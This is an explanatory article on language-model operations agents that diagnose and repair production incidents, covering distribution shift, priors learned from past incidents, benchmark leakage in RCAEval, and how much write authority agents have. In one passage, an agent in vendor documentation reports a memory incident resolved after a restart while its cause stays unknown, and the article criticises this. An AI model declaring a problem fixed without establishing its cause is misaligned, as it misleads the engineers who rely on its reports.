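# Why AI agents that rely on past patterns fail in unstable production systems, and where they can safely act alone

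## Agents in software operations and the meaning of distribution shift

Commerce, communication, finance and much public infrastructure depend on online services that have to work at every hour. A production system is one of these services in live use, together with the machines, networks and databases it runs on. Operations engineers monitor the system, diagnose problems and fix them. Since about 2023, researchers and cloud companies have given part of that job to operations agents, which are programs built on language models, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots. An operations agent chooses its own queries and tools to investigate a production system and sometimes to repair it.

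Such agents rely on written procedures, records of past failures and what the model learned in training. These are a good guide while the service behaves as it did before. But production systems change constantly, through new releases, new traffic and new dependencies, and an agent may then face a failure unlike any it has learned from. Distribution shift is the statistical term for this difference between the situations a program learned from and the ones it now encounters.

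### One incident from alert to recovery

An incident is a period in which a service breaks, or credibly threatens to break, its performance targets. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), gives an example. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in an unlimited cache (a store of data held in memory). As memory use climbs, the program stops more and more often to reclaim space, which slows payments. The checkout service's calls time out, so it sends them again. These retries add traffic, which adds delay, until the service misses its target and an alert goes off.

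The on-call engineer starts with telemetry, the data a system records about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 papers on language models in operations, divide traditional telemetry into metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (records of single events) and traces (the path of one request through many services). Records of recent releases also help. The alert and the slow payments are symptoms, and the abandoned orders are the business impact. The root cause is the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, here the configuration of the new release. Zhao and colleagues point out that a root cause need not be the first event or the component with the strangest readings, and that an incident can have several root causes.

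One possible repair is a restart, which empties the memory and speeds up payments until the cache fills again. Another is a rollback to the previous version, which removes the cause. Either might appear in a runbook, a written procedure for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of incident. Even after a rollback, recovery is complete only once the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

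Retries sometimes keep a service overloaded after the event that triggered the overload has ended, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small case. One server handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. Between second 200 and second 400, the load jumps to 20 requests per second. It then returns to 9.5, which the server handled without trouble before, but 600 seconds later the queue has still not emptied. The server needs ten seconds to clear a queue of about 100 requests, and clients give up after nine, so it spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting while their retries refill the queue. When Alvaro and colleagues throttled the load to 8 requests per second, the queue drained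 quickly. In the payment incident, a rollback could likewise remove the cause and still leave the checkout retries overloading the service.

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a collection by Huang and colleagues of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, more than half of them sustained by retries. Metastable failures may also take forms other than overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a large gaming platform in which the failure appeared as oscillation. It traces such failures to a cycle in which each component's corrective action destabilises another.

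### The loop that an agent runs

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for operations engineers, describes how human troubleshooters work in a loop. They look at the telemetry, propose possible causes, and test each one. They can test a cause by comparing it with the observed state of the system or by "treating" the system, which means changing it in a controlled way and watching the result. In a major outage, the guide advises making the service work as well as it can before looking for the root cause, though newcomers find this unsettling.

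An operations agent runs much the same loop in software. The language model itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, feeds it telemetry, turns its requests into real queries and commands, and returns the results. In the payment incident the loop might go like this:

1. Observe: the harness passes the alert and the latency figures to the model.
2. Form a hypothesis: the model lists the new release, a surge in traffic and a slow database as possible causes.
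3. Query: the agent requests memory graphs and release records, and finds that memory began to climb when the new version went live.
4. Act: it recommends a rollback or, if it has permission, carries one out.
5. Check: it reads latency and queue lengths again, and returns to its hypotheses if the service has not recovered.

Older automation followed the same steps for every incident, whereas an agent's next query depends on what the last one returned. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it does at least two of four things: has an explicit operational goal, keeps a lasting record of the investigation or its hypotheses, repeatedly selects observations or tools, and uses new evidence to decide whether to stop, escalate or act. Escalating means stopping and handing the incident to a person.

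They also define the loop formally. Each decision depends on the agent's current view of the candidate causes, the observations so far, a map of service dependencies, and the agent's stored operational knowledge, tools and permissions. The decision may be a query, a test, a change to the system, an escalation or a stop. Any change must be one the agent may make without a new human decision. More observations can reduce the agent's uncertainty about the cause, but they cannot expand the set of changes it may make on its own.

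### Advice, investigation and write authority

A read-only agent can mislead an engineer, but an agent with write authority, meaning permission to change the production system, can make an incident worse on its own. A product called an "agent" may be either kind. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by the strongest behaviour in its evaluation, regardless of what its designers intended for it later.

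| Role | What the system does | What people do | Systems in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Summarises, explains and recommends | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | 14 |
| Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Approve conclusions and make all changes | 6 |
| Supervised operator | Prepares or executes a change that a person has approved | Authorise each change | 0 |
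| Bounded closed loop | Investigates and executes pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions | 2 |

Some advisers use several models to reach a diagnosis through discussion or voting. They still count as advisers here because somebody else selected the evidence they use.

The two systems with write authority are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, executes the steps its tooling supports, and passes the rest to an engineer. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS uses several cooperating agents and can undo its own changes. Its designers tested it on interactive benchmarks, which are test environments with deliberately introduced faults. None of the 22 systems has the survey's strongest grade of evidence, a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and side effects.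 Twelve have evidence from deployment or user studies, but most of it concerns advice and investigation.

The audit covers research published up to August 2026 and excludes claims supported only by marketing, so it contains little about how much authority commercial agents already have. Microsoft gives its Azure SRE Agent read access by default. A customer can then grant it write permissions and choose whether a person must approve each change or the agent can act immediately on its own. Within its permissions, the agent can restart, resize and reconfigure almost any resource, although Microsoft blocks deletions. AWS (2026) released its DevOps Agent for general use on 31 March 2026. That agent starts investigating when an alert arrives and, according to AWS, returns a plan with steps to validate the repair and to reverse it. AWS's *What's new* reports that since 25 August 2026 the agent can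 also create or modify resources at an operator's explicit request, though this option is off by default. Product documentation like this describes permissions but does not report how often the repairs work or cause harm.

### Distribution shift in symbols

Let x stand for the telemetry of an incident and y for its cause. An agent learns from incidents in which each pair of telemetry and cause turns up with some probability, P(x, y). It then has to act on incidents that follow a distribution Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

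P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same definition for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. Three forms are standard:

- In covariate shift, the mix of telemetry changes, but any given telemetry still points to the same causes with the same probabilities.
- In label shift, some causes become more common and others rarer, but each cause still produces the telemetry it always did.
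- In concept shift, the relation between telemetry and cause itself changes, so that the same readings come to mean something else.

The form of shift to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. In operations, the cause produces the telemetry, much as a disease produces symptoms. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classes medical diagnosis as a problem where the label determines the inputs, and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends label shift as the natural assumption for such problems. The parallel with medicine is limited, however, because a new software release can change the readings an old fault produces, whereas a disease's symptoms stay roughly the same from year to year.

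According to the same chapter, nobody can learn a classifier that is robust to the change without some assumption about how P and Q relate. Its example is a world in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is now a dog and every dog a cat, so nothing in the pictures reveals the switch. The equivalent in operations would be an incident whose memory graph looks exactly as it did in twenty earlier incidents but whose cause is different.

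An agent has one advantage over the classifier in that example, because its x is not fixed. It can request another trace, read the release records or run a harmless test, and any of these may separate two causes that had looked identical. But it will look for this evidence only if something prompts it to recheck its first answer.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about language models in general. They report that earlier machine-learning methods lose much of their accuracy after even minor changes to the system they monitor. They expect language models to adapt better because these models were trained on data from many platforms and can look up current documents without retraining. This is a plausible reason to build such agents, but they offer it as motivation for their survey, and it does not replace tests on incidents that are new to the models.

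### Unfamiliar incidents and pattern matching

An unfamiliar incident is one whose cause, or combination of causes, is absent from or very rare in what the agent learned from. A familiar incident can still be hard to diagnose. If the unbounded cache is in one of several hundred services and the crucial traces are missing, the incident is hard, but memory leaks are among the most familiar faults, and better telemetry or a more patient search would probably solve it. An entirely new fault may be easy to diagnose if it produces a clear error message. Familiarity also depends on the agent, since a fault that one company's engineers see every month may be new to a model that has never been given their records. A combination of familiar faults can also be unfamiliar, as when a memory leak and a retry storm occur together and each hides some of the other's symptoms.

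A low score on hard incidents does not show that an agent fails on unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues note that benchmarks commonly assume one injected fault and a known list of candidate causes. Production systems also have faults that interact and causes that are not on the map of services.

Pattern matching here means choosing an answer because the situation resembles earlier ones, without checking the cause. Google's guide describes a case where such a resemblance was misleading. An application on the company's hosting platform had become nearly ten times slower. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one database operation, which often indicates a poorly chosen index, so the obvious repair was to add a better one. While tracing requests to find out which index to add, the engineers saw that images had slowed down too. The images did not come from that database,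 so an index could not explain the problem. The cause was a security scanner. Because of an old bug, its probing had created thousands of unnecessary entries in an access list, and the application went through that list on every request.

It was reasonable to suspect the index. Resemblance to past incidents is an easy way to come up with hypotheses, and Google advises engineers to test the likely ones first. Relying on resemblance becomes pattern matching when the hypothesis is never tested.

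Microsoft's documentation for its agent gives a borderline example. At 3:47 in the morning an alert reports high memory use. The agent finds memory at 94 per cent and rising, finds no recent releases, and retrieves a note that a restart resolved a similar incident before. It recommends a restart, an engineer approves, memory falls to 42 per cent, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The agent checked the release history, so it was not relying on resemblance alone. But the example doesn't establish why memory was growing, and a restart in the payment incident would have produced the same drop while the cache began to fill again. The restart is easy to defend as a stopgap in the middle of the night, but it is harder to defend declaring the incident resolved.

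An agent gets its patterns from several sources. Pretraining, the model's initial training on a very large body of text, gives it general knowledge of how software fails. Fine-tuning trains it further on narrower material. One of the advisers in the audit, for example, learned to suggest causes and repairs from more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Retrieval gives the model records of past incidents when a new one begins, without changing the model itself. AWS's agent, for instance, has stored what it learns about a customer's system since August 2026, and since September it has also recorded users' corrections so that later investigations of the same alarm can avoid the mistake. Runbooks add procedures that engineers have written down.

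Whether current agents do more than match these patterns is an empirical question. The loop lets an agent test a hypothesis, but the agent may not do so. A correct answer on a familiar incident does not settle the question, because the agent could have reached it either by noticing a resemblance to past incidents or by properly testing its hypothesis.

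## What agents learn from past incidents

Many incidents are repeats. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial study in which 36.2 per cent of the incidents with a troubleshooting guide had occurred at least twice. It also cites Microsoft figures showing that attaching the right guide to a serious incident cut the average time to mitigate it from about 18 hours to 13. An agent that remembers past incidents therefore has an advantage.

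### Learning by average error

Programs that train on past incidents usually do so by reducing their average error. A typical example is the diagnostic program that Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs*, built for services made up of many small programs. It gives every component a probability of being at fault. The loss for one incident is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true culprit, and training lowers the average loss over all N past incidents:

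L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true culprit)

This formula rewards any regularity that helps to predict the culprit, even if it has nothing to do with how the fault arose. Suppose the payment service caused 70 of a company's 100 past incidents, the checkout service 20 and the database 10. A program that reads no telemetry and gives each component a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. If it gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, its loss falls to 0.80, the lowest possible without telemetry. Training therefore pushes a program towards predicting each component as often as it caused past incidents.

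Relying on past counts is reasonable while the rates hold, and an engineer with years on call does much the same. But suppose the company rewrites its payment service and moves to a new database, and the database now causes 70 incidents in 100 and payments only 10. The counting program's loss rises to 1.97, far worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving all three components equal probability.

Fine-tuning a language model on solved incidents minimises the same kind of average, taken over the words of the correct answers. Records of past incidents that the model reads during a diagnosis can similarly bias its answer towards the causes of those incidents.

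### Prior and likelihood

Bayes' rule separates what counting supplies from what the telemetry supplies. With x for the telemetry and y for the cause, as before,

P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y) is the prior, the probability of each cause before anyone reads the current incident's telemetry. P(x | y) is the likelihood, the probability of these readings if y were the cause. Suppose the readings are three times as probable under a database fault as under a payment fault. With the old rates, payments score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the database scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so a payment fault is still more than twice as likely. With equal priors, a database fault would be three times as likely. Each answer is reasonable given its prior, but the agent goes wrong when it keeps using the old prior after the rates have changed.

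The main ways of learning from history supply different parts of this product:

| What the agent learns from | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|
| Counts of past culprits | The prior |
| Training on labelled incidents | Prior and likelihood, mixed together |
| Records of similar incidents, read during diagnosis | Some of each, including the name of an earlier culprit |
| Telemetry from periods without faults | Part of the likelihood: how common a reading is when nothing is wrong |
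| Rules for telling one kind of fault from another | The likelihood |
| Pretraining on general text | The likelihood in general terms, with little about this system's fault rates |

Label shift (a change in how common the causes are) makes the prior inaccurate, and concept shift (a change in what the readings mean) makes the likelihood inaccurate. A program trained on labelled incidents learns P(y | x), the probability of a cause given the telemetry, directly rather than learning the prior and likelihood separately. A high score on past incidents therefore doesn't show how much the program relied on the telemetry and how much on which causes were common.

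### A ranking that ignores the telemetry

Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, measured how well the prior performs on its own. He had set out to test whether a map of the connections between services improves diagnosis, and found no reliable effect. While checking his work, he found that the benchmark itself revealed much about the correct answers.

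The benchmark is RCAEval. Its first part contains 375 incidents, which its makers created by injecting faults into three demonstration systems. A program has to rank a system's services so that the faulty one comes as high as possible. AC@k is the share of incidents in which the faulty service is among the top k, and the headline score averages this over five values of k:

Avg@5 = (AC@1 + AC@2 + AC@3 + AC@4 + AC@5) / 5

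An incident therefore scores 1 if the faulty service is ranked first, 0.8 if it is second, and so on down to 0.2 for fifth place and 0 below that. A random ranking of n services scores 3/n on average. The three systems have 12, 23 and 70 services in their telemetry, so random rankings would average 0.25, 0.13 and 0.04.

Buljić tested each method on both familiar and unfamiliar systems. For familiar systems, he divided the incidents into six groups, balanced by system and type of fault, and tested on each group in turn. For unfamiliar systems, he held out one whole system at a time.

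| Method | Familiar systems (Avg@5) | New system (Avg@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.137 | 0.146 |
| Prior only, no telemetry | 0.488 | 0.192 |
| Largest deviation from normal, no training | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Plain neural network | 0.864 | 0.671 |
| Graph network with its connections removed | 0.862 | 0.512 |
| Graph network | 0.867 | 0.613 |

The second row comes from a program that uses only a record of which services were at fault in the training incidents. It put the faulty service in its top five in 99.7 per cent of the test incidents without using any data from them. It could do so because RCAEval injected faults into only five services in each system.

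The 0.488 is lower than the score of about 0.6 that a program would get by listing the five names in random order, so ordering the five by count was worse than chance. This is probably because the benchmark spreads its faults evenly over the five services. A service with many incidents in the test group then has few in the training groups, and counting ranks it too low. If so, 0.488 understates what a program gains from knowing which services the benchmark targets.

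The score of 0.192 on new systems probably overstates how much the prior helps there. Almost all of it comes from one system, which scored 0.560, while the others scored 0.016 and 0.000. Buljić notes that in 374 of the 375 incidents, no candidate service had ever been at fault in the training systems. Every candidate then has a count of zero, and the order depends on how the program breaks ties. A random order scores 0.146, so it's doubtful that the counts carried over at all.

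The trained networks also lost accuracy on new systems. Buljić reasons that a network that had learned only the prior would lose about as much as the prior did (0.296), while one that had learned to recognise faults in general would lose about as little as the deviation rule. The plain network lost 0.193 and the graph network 0.254. Both losses are nearer to the prior's, so he hypothesises that these networks had learned the prior more than they had learned to recognise faults. The network with its connections removed fits this hypothesis badly, because it lost 0.350, and losing a prior worth 0.296 can hardly explain all of that.

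To pull the parts apart, he built another model that scores each service i as a sum:

sᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ + rᵢ

Here p comes from the counts of past culprits, e from the service's own telemetry and r from its connections to other services. Bayes' rule has the same form once one takes logarithms, since the log prior and the log likelihood add up. After training the full model, Buljić scored it again with some of the terms left out:

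| Terms used | Familiar systems (Avg@5) | New system (Avg@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, telemetry and connections | 0.915 | 0.747 |
| Telemetry and connections | 0.850 | 0.747 |
| Telemetry only | 0.853 | 0.673 |
| Connections only | 0.800 | 0.692 |
| Prior only | 0.488 | 0.079 |

The 0.079 again comes from tie-breaking. On familiar systems, the prior added 0.065 and raised the model clearly above the plain network, an advantage that held in all six groups (p = 0.031, the smallest value that six groups can produce). On new systems, the prior added nothing, and the score without it fell to 0.747, from 0.850 on familiar systems. Removing a diagnostic program's memory of past culprits is therefore not enough to make it portable, because part of what it has learned about reading telemetry is also specific to the systems it learned from.

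These results have limits. Leaving out a term after training shows what the trained model relies on, but a model trained without that term might do better. With only three systems to hold out, the p-value for any difference on new systems cannot fall below 0.25. The programs are also small neural networks that lack a language model's general knowledge. The deviation rule is not a safe substitute for learning either, since its score fell to zero when Buljić hid all the telemetry of the faulty service in a second set of 90 incidents.

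RCAEval's scores are also hard to trust because its column names differ between systems and between types of fault. A program that looks for one fixed name finds nothing in 250 of the 375 incidents and fills the gaps with zeros without reporting an error. It could still get a respectable score from the prior. Buljić also blames the column names for the uneven results of BARO, a published method that scored 0.880 on one system but 0.557 and 0.277 on the other two. On those two systems, the list of candidates also includes monitoring addresses that are not services.

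### Transfer to new components and new systems

Xie and colleagues made a smaller change than holding out a whole system, which changes nearly everything at once. They kept the systems and fault types the same, and for each type they trained on 60 per cent of the faulty components and tested on the other 40 per cent. This imitates a known kind of fault occurring in a component that has not had it before. They used 1,099 incidents from an online system and two sets of injected faults, of 489 and 700 incidents.

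Two earlier programs, DiagFusion and TVDiag, lost a good deal of accuracy. Both turn the telemetry into alerts and learn a representation of each one, so they have no representation for a new alert. DeepHunt and the program by Xie and colleagues use the telemetry directly and lost less accuracy. Xie and colleagues also apply the same scoring function to every component, which probably makes their program less likely to memorise which components were faulty in the past. It identified the faulty component more reliably than the type of fault, which they attribute to how much the telemetry differs between components.

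The test is less demanding than it may sound, because the researchers drew the 60 per cent separately for each type of fault. A component withheld for processor faults could still appear in training with a network fault. The test therefore shows that the program could spot trouble in new combinations of component and fault within the system it was trained on.

In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, on 80 incidents from a bank's system. The incidents came from OpenRCA, a public benchmark that also covers a telecoms company and an online market. They then applied the model to four other datasets without further training.

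For each new system, the model received the list of components, the list of possible fault types where the question required it, and a profile of the system's normal behaviour. The profile records, for each metric or log message, the share of fault-free periods in which the usual alarm rule would flag it. In the bank's system, the rule flagged one memory metric in 97 per cent of fault-free periods because the program reclaims memory every few minutes. It flagged another metric only 17 times in ten days, 13 of them during incidents. Without the profile, an agent that sees both alarms cannot tell that only the second is informative. In terms of Bayes' rule, the profile gives the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong.

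Lee and colleagues compared their model with FoundRoot, a larger model that also had not trained on these four datasets. An answer is fully correct here if it correctly identifies everything the question asks for, which may include the component, the type of fault and the time it began.

| Dataset | Incidents | Component correct: Lee / FoundRoot | Fully correct: Lee / FoundRoot |
|---|---|---|---|
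| DejaVu-A | 63 | 44.2% / 41.3% | 10.7% / 1.6% |
| DejaVu-B | 90 | 40.4% / 38.9% | 6.4% / 0.0% |
| Eadro-SN | 10 | 70.0% / 70.0% | 70.0% / 40.0% |
| GAIA | 255 | 68.6% / 88.6% | not scored |

The transferred model found the faulty component about as well as FoundRoot on three datasets and clearly worse on the largest. It did better on the type and timing of the fault, which FoundRoot had not been trained to report. It had answered 48.7 per cent of the bank's own incidents fully correctly, a far higher share than on the two DejaVu datasets, though the datasets may also differ in difficulty.

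The comparison includes no untrained model with the same profiles, so it is unclear how much the training on the bank contributed. Results from OpenRCA suggest that the profiles account for much of the improvement. Across its three systems, the untrained model answered about 4 per cent of incidents fully correctly with the usual input and 20 per cent with the profiles. Training on each system's own incidents raised that to 33 per cent. This is encouraging for operators, because a profile requires knowing when past incidents happened but not what caused them.

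The method needs enough normal history. With only 1.7 hours of it, accuracy on the bank's incidents dropped by 29.1 percentage points, although half a day was nearly enough on average across the three systems. The profiles also used fault-free periods from before and after each incident, but an agent has only the earlier ones during a live incident. The method assumes that normal behaviour stays much the same over the profiling period.

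### What local experience adds

An agent may misdiagnose an incident because it works through the evidence badly or because it doesn't know what the evidence means in that system. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate these causes in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* They extracted the unusual readings from each incident in advance and gave every version of their agent the same set, so that they could vary its procedure and its knowledge of the system one at a time.

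The knowledge consisted of written rules about which readings distinguish one fault from another. To get them, the researchers ran the agent on 70 faults in one deployment of OpenRCA's online market. They gave a second agent the correct answers, had it trace each answer back to the evidence, and collected the rules that would have helped. They then tested the rules on 78 faults in a second deployment with the same layout and fault types but its own component instances.

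Without rules, the agent got 11 of the 78 fully right (14.1 per cent). With the mined rules it got 28 (35.9 per cent), a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It got 19 with rules that researchers wrote by hand with an AI assistant, and 15 with a control set that a model wrote from the names of the faults and metrics without seeing any incidents. The gap between the control and the mined rules was large but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so seeing real incidents probably helps, but this is not proven.

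The agent did not lack a procedure, since its instructions prescribed five steps. Removing those steps raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 22 without the mined rules and from 28 to 33 with them, though neither gain was significant after correction. The mined rules include some procedural advice, so the test does not fully separate the effect of procedure from that of knowledge about faults. Even so, it is better evidence of a transferable likelihood than the other tests provide, because the rules describe types of fault and the agent had to find them in instances it had not seen. However, the transfer was between very similar cases, and most tests were run only once.

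Giving an agent old cases to read works less well than giving it rules. Lee and colleagues showed their small model, before any training, one solved incident along with each new one. Without an example, the model named the right component first in 16 per cent of incidents. When the same component was at fault in the example, this rose to 56 per cent. Hiding the component names in that example reduced it to 21 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the name. When a different component was at fault in the example, the model copied that component's name in 44 per cent of its answers, and its accuracy fell to 9 per cent.

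Larger models are less suggestible, but Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness. They gave four models the three most similar solved cases for each new incident. Average accuracy rose only from 36.1 to 38.4 per cent. The two weakest models improved, but the two strongest got worse. GPT-5.5 fell from 51.2 to 45.3 per cent.

OpsHarness, a system for diagnosing incidents, turns cases into lessons before reusing them. After each diagnosis, an engineer marks it right or wrong and supplies the true cause. The system compares successful and failed investigations, looks for the step where a failed one went wrong, and proposes a change to its stored workflows, rules or tools. A useful rule might be that the number of database sessions fluctuates with load and should not decide a diagnosis alone. This rule comes from a real case at a cloud provider, where an engineer blamed the database after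 its sessions fell from 391 to 52, but repairing it did not help. The true cause was a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 per cent.

The harness tests each change twice before adopting it. The change must improve accuracy or cost on the incidents it came from, without making the other materially worse, and it must do no harm on a separate sample of past incidents. Huang and colleagues let the harness learn from the earliest 80 per cent of the incidents in OpenRCA and RCAEval and tested it on the latest 20 per cent. It named the complete root cause first in 59.0 per cent of cases. Without learning, it averaged 43.4 per cent across the four models in their results table, although their text gives 41.4 per cent.

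Some of this gain may again come from knowing which services tend to fail. When the same few services fail throughout a benchmark, as Buljić found in RCAEval, lessons from earlier incidents can include the names of the services likely to have caused later ones. Huang and colleagues did not compare their harness with a ranking made without telemetry. The test sets are also small, with about 18 incidents for each RCAEval system and 11 for the telecoms company.

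The two checks were essential. The full harness was tested on the earlier incidents in twelve batches and reached 83 per cent accuracy in the last one, against 43 per cent for a version that never learned. A version that adopted lessons without the full checks ended at 33 per cent, worse than not learning at all. In one case, the harness had failed on several network faults and proposed giving network anomalies more weight. That fixed those cases, but in the next batch it misdiagnosed processor and memory faults as network faults, though it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

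Huang and colleagues also report results from the cloud provider itself, which they call Company A. On a dataset of 88 confirmed anomalies during software changes, agents using OpsHarness ranked the right cause first in 74 per cent of cases, averaged over six combinations of model and agent program. Without it, the same agents did so in 24 per cent. Huang and colleagues developed OpsHarness themselves, and several of them work at ByteDance. The data come from production, and on-call engineers supplied the labels, but the results measure only diagnosis of recorded anomalies, not whether incidents ended sooner or whether any repair did damage.

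The company's daily use of OpsHarness shows that memory is useful but depends on failures repeating. When lookups in one service began to fail, OpsHarness ranked the true cause, a database synchronisation fault, only third. An engineer confirmed the cause, and OpsHarness stored the chain of events. When the same failure returned the next day, OpsHarness ranked the cause first and finished in under two minutes.

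Most of the agent's remaining errors occurred the first time it encountered a kind of fault. A change to the system can also make the agent's stored lessons wrong. The harness corrects or deletes a lesson once later diagnoses contradict it, but until then the outdated lesson continues to influence the agent's answers.

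## How production systems depart from their history

Lessons from past incidents can go out of date when the company changes its software or when other kinds of incident become more common. Zhao and colleagues note that the relations between services, versions and machines change whenever a platform scales a service or deploys a release, and warn that a procedure that was safe before such a change may be unsafe after it. How much an agent loses depends on which part of its knowledge the change affects. As before, P describes the incidents the agent learned from, Q describes those it now meets, x is the telemetry and y is the cause.

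### Changed inputs

In covariate shift, the readings change but their meaning stays the same:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

A traffic surge can make an agent less accurate even if everything it learned is still true. Suppose an agent diagnoses 95 per cent of incidents correctly in ordinary traffic, but only 60 per cent in heavy traffic, where it has had few cases to learn from. If one incident in ten happens in heavy traffic, the agent is right 91.5 per cent of the time overall. If a month of sales raises that share to half, its accuracy drops to 77.5 per cent.

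More experience of heavy traffic would cure this kind of shift, but the covariate shift assumption alone guarantees little about how well a rule learned from old cases will work on new ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example. On a line of evenly spaced points, the old cases occupy every second point and all have the label 0. The new cases occupy the points in between and all have the label 1. No point has two labels, so the assumption holds, and the two sets cover almost the same stretch of the line. Yet the best simple rule for the old cases gets nearly all the new ones wrong.

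Telemetry made up of thousands of numbers hardly ever repeats exactly. The fact that identical readings still have identical causes therefore helps little unless similar readings also tend to have the same cause. In practice, a surge also makes overload more common relative to other faults, so the frequencies of the causes change along with the inputs.

### Changed frequencies of causes

In symbols, label shift means:

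P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

Take an invented service with two kinds of fault. Cause A is a database fault and cause B a network fault. The symptom is a timeout at checkout, which appears in 60 per cent of database incidents and 30 per cent of network incidents. In the past, 90 per cent of incidents came from the database. When the agent sees the symptom and answers "database", it is right this often:

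P(A | symptom) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.57 = 94.7%

The company then migrates to a more reliable database on a more complicated network. Database faults now cause 40 per cent of incidents and network faults 60 per cent, though each still produces the symptom as often as before:

Q(A | symptom) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 = 57.1%

An agent that keeps its old priors still reports 95 per cent confidence. Its answer is still the best single guess, and would remain so until the database's share of incidents fell below one third. But the agent is now wrong 43 times in 100 instead of five. If the company lets it repair the database without approval whenever its confidence exceeds 90 per cent, many of the repairs will be unnecessary.

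This kind of shift can be corrected without diagnosing a single new incident. The symptom used to appear in 57 per cent of all incidents and now appears in 42 per cent. If an engineer trusts that the two symptom probabilities are unchanged, the database's new share, a, follows from

0.6a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.42

which gives a = 0.4, the true value. The correction works only if the frequencies are all that has changed.

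### Changed meanings

Concept shift means that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). A change in frequencies alone also has this effect, as the fall from 94.7 to 57.1 per cent shows. The harder case is a change in the readings that each cause produces:

P(x | y) ≠ Q(x | y)

A new retry policy, for example, can change what a jump in requests means. Suppose the checkout service used to stop after one failed call to payments and now tries five times. A jump in requests to payments used to mean more customers, but now it may mean that payments is slow and checkout is retrying its calls. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault elsewhere look more abnormal than the service where the fault began.

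A renamed metric can mislead an agent in the same way as RCAEval's mismatched column names. The agent's stored query returns no data under the old name, and if the harness treats an empty result as "no anomaly", a system with a memory leak looks healthy.

A migration can change both frequencies and meanings. Zhao and colleagues describe this on serverless platforms, which run a company's code without giving it a fixed machine. The possible causes of a failure then also include limits on how many copies of the code may run at once, and the decisive evidence may stay inside the provider's systems. Operators generally can't restart a particular instance, so they can no longer follow a note that a restart fixed the problem last time.

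### A cause the agent does not consider

A cause may also be absent from everything the agent learned:

P(C) = 0, while Q(C) > 0

Suppose that a new access-control service, cause C, now accounts for 30 per cent of the invented company's incidents and produces the symptom in 90 per cent of them. The database causes 28 per cent of all incidents and the network 42 per cent. A diagnosis of "database" is then right in only 29.8 per cent of incidents with the symptom, while C causes 47.9 per cent of them. If an agent's prior for C is zero, its posterior is also zero, however well C explains the telemetry, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

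The table compares an agent that keeps its old priors with one that re-estimates them from how often the symptom occurs. The third row shows a separate case where a new retry policy swaps the two symptom probabilities after the migration.

| Situation | Incidents with the symptom | "Database" is right | Confidence with old priors | Confidence with re-estimated priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | 57.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
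| After the migration | 42.0% | 57.1% | 94.7% | 57.1% |
| Symptom probabilities also swapped | 48.0% | 25.0% | 94.7% | 75.0% |
| Cause C added instead | 56.4% | 29.8% | 94.7% | 93.6% |

In the last row, the symptom is almost as common as it was before the migration, so the second agent concludes that the old priors have returned. Its correction makes it overconfident.

A language model rarely gives a possible cause a probability of exactly zero, because its training data covers far more kinds of failure than any one company has seen. But a diagnostic program with a fixed list of causes gives zero probability to any cause not on the list. An agent that draws up a short list of hypotheses early on and never adds to it effectively does the same.

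### A limit on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong when it moves to new conditions. Their theorem covers classifiers that choose between two answers. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the operator collects more telemetry, it reads:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

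- h is the rule that the classifier has learned, and err_P(h) and err_Q(h) are the shares of old and new incidents it gets wrong.
- d(P, Q) measures how far the telemetry has moved. For any two rules of the kind the classifier could have learned, compare how often they disagree on old telemetry with how often they disagree on new telemetry. The largest gap over all pairs of rules is ½ d.
- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule can achieve.

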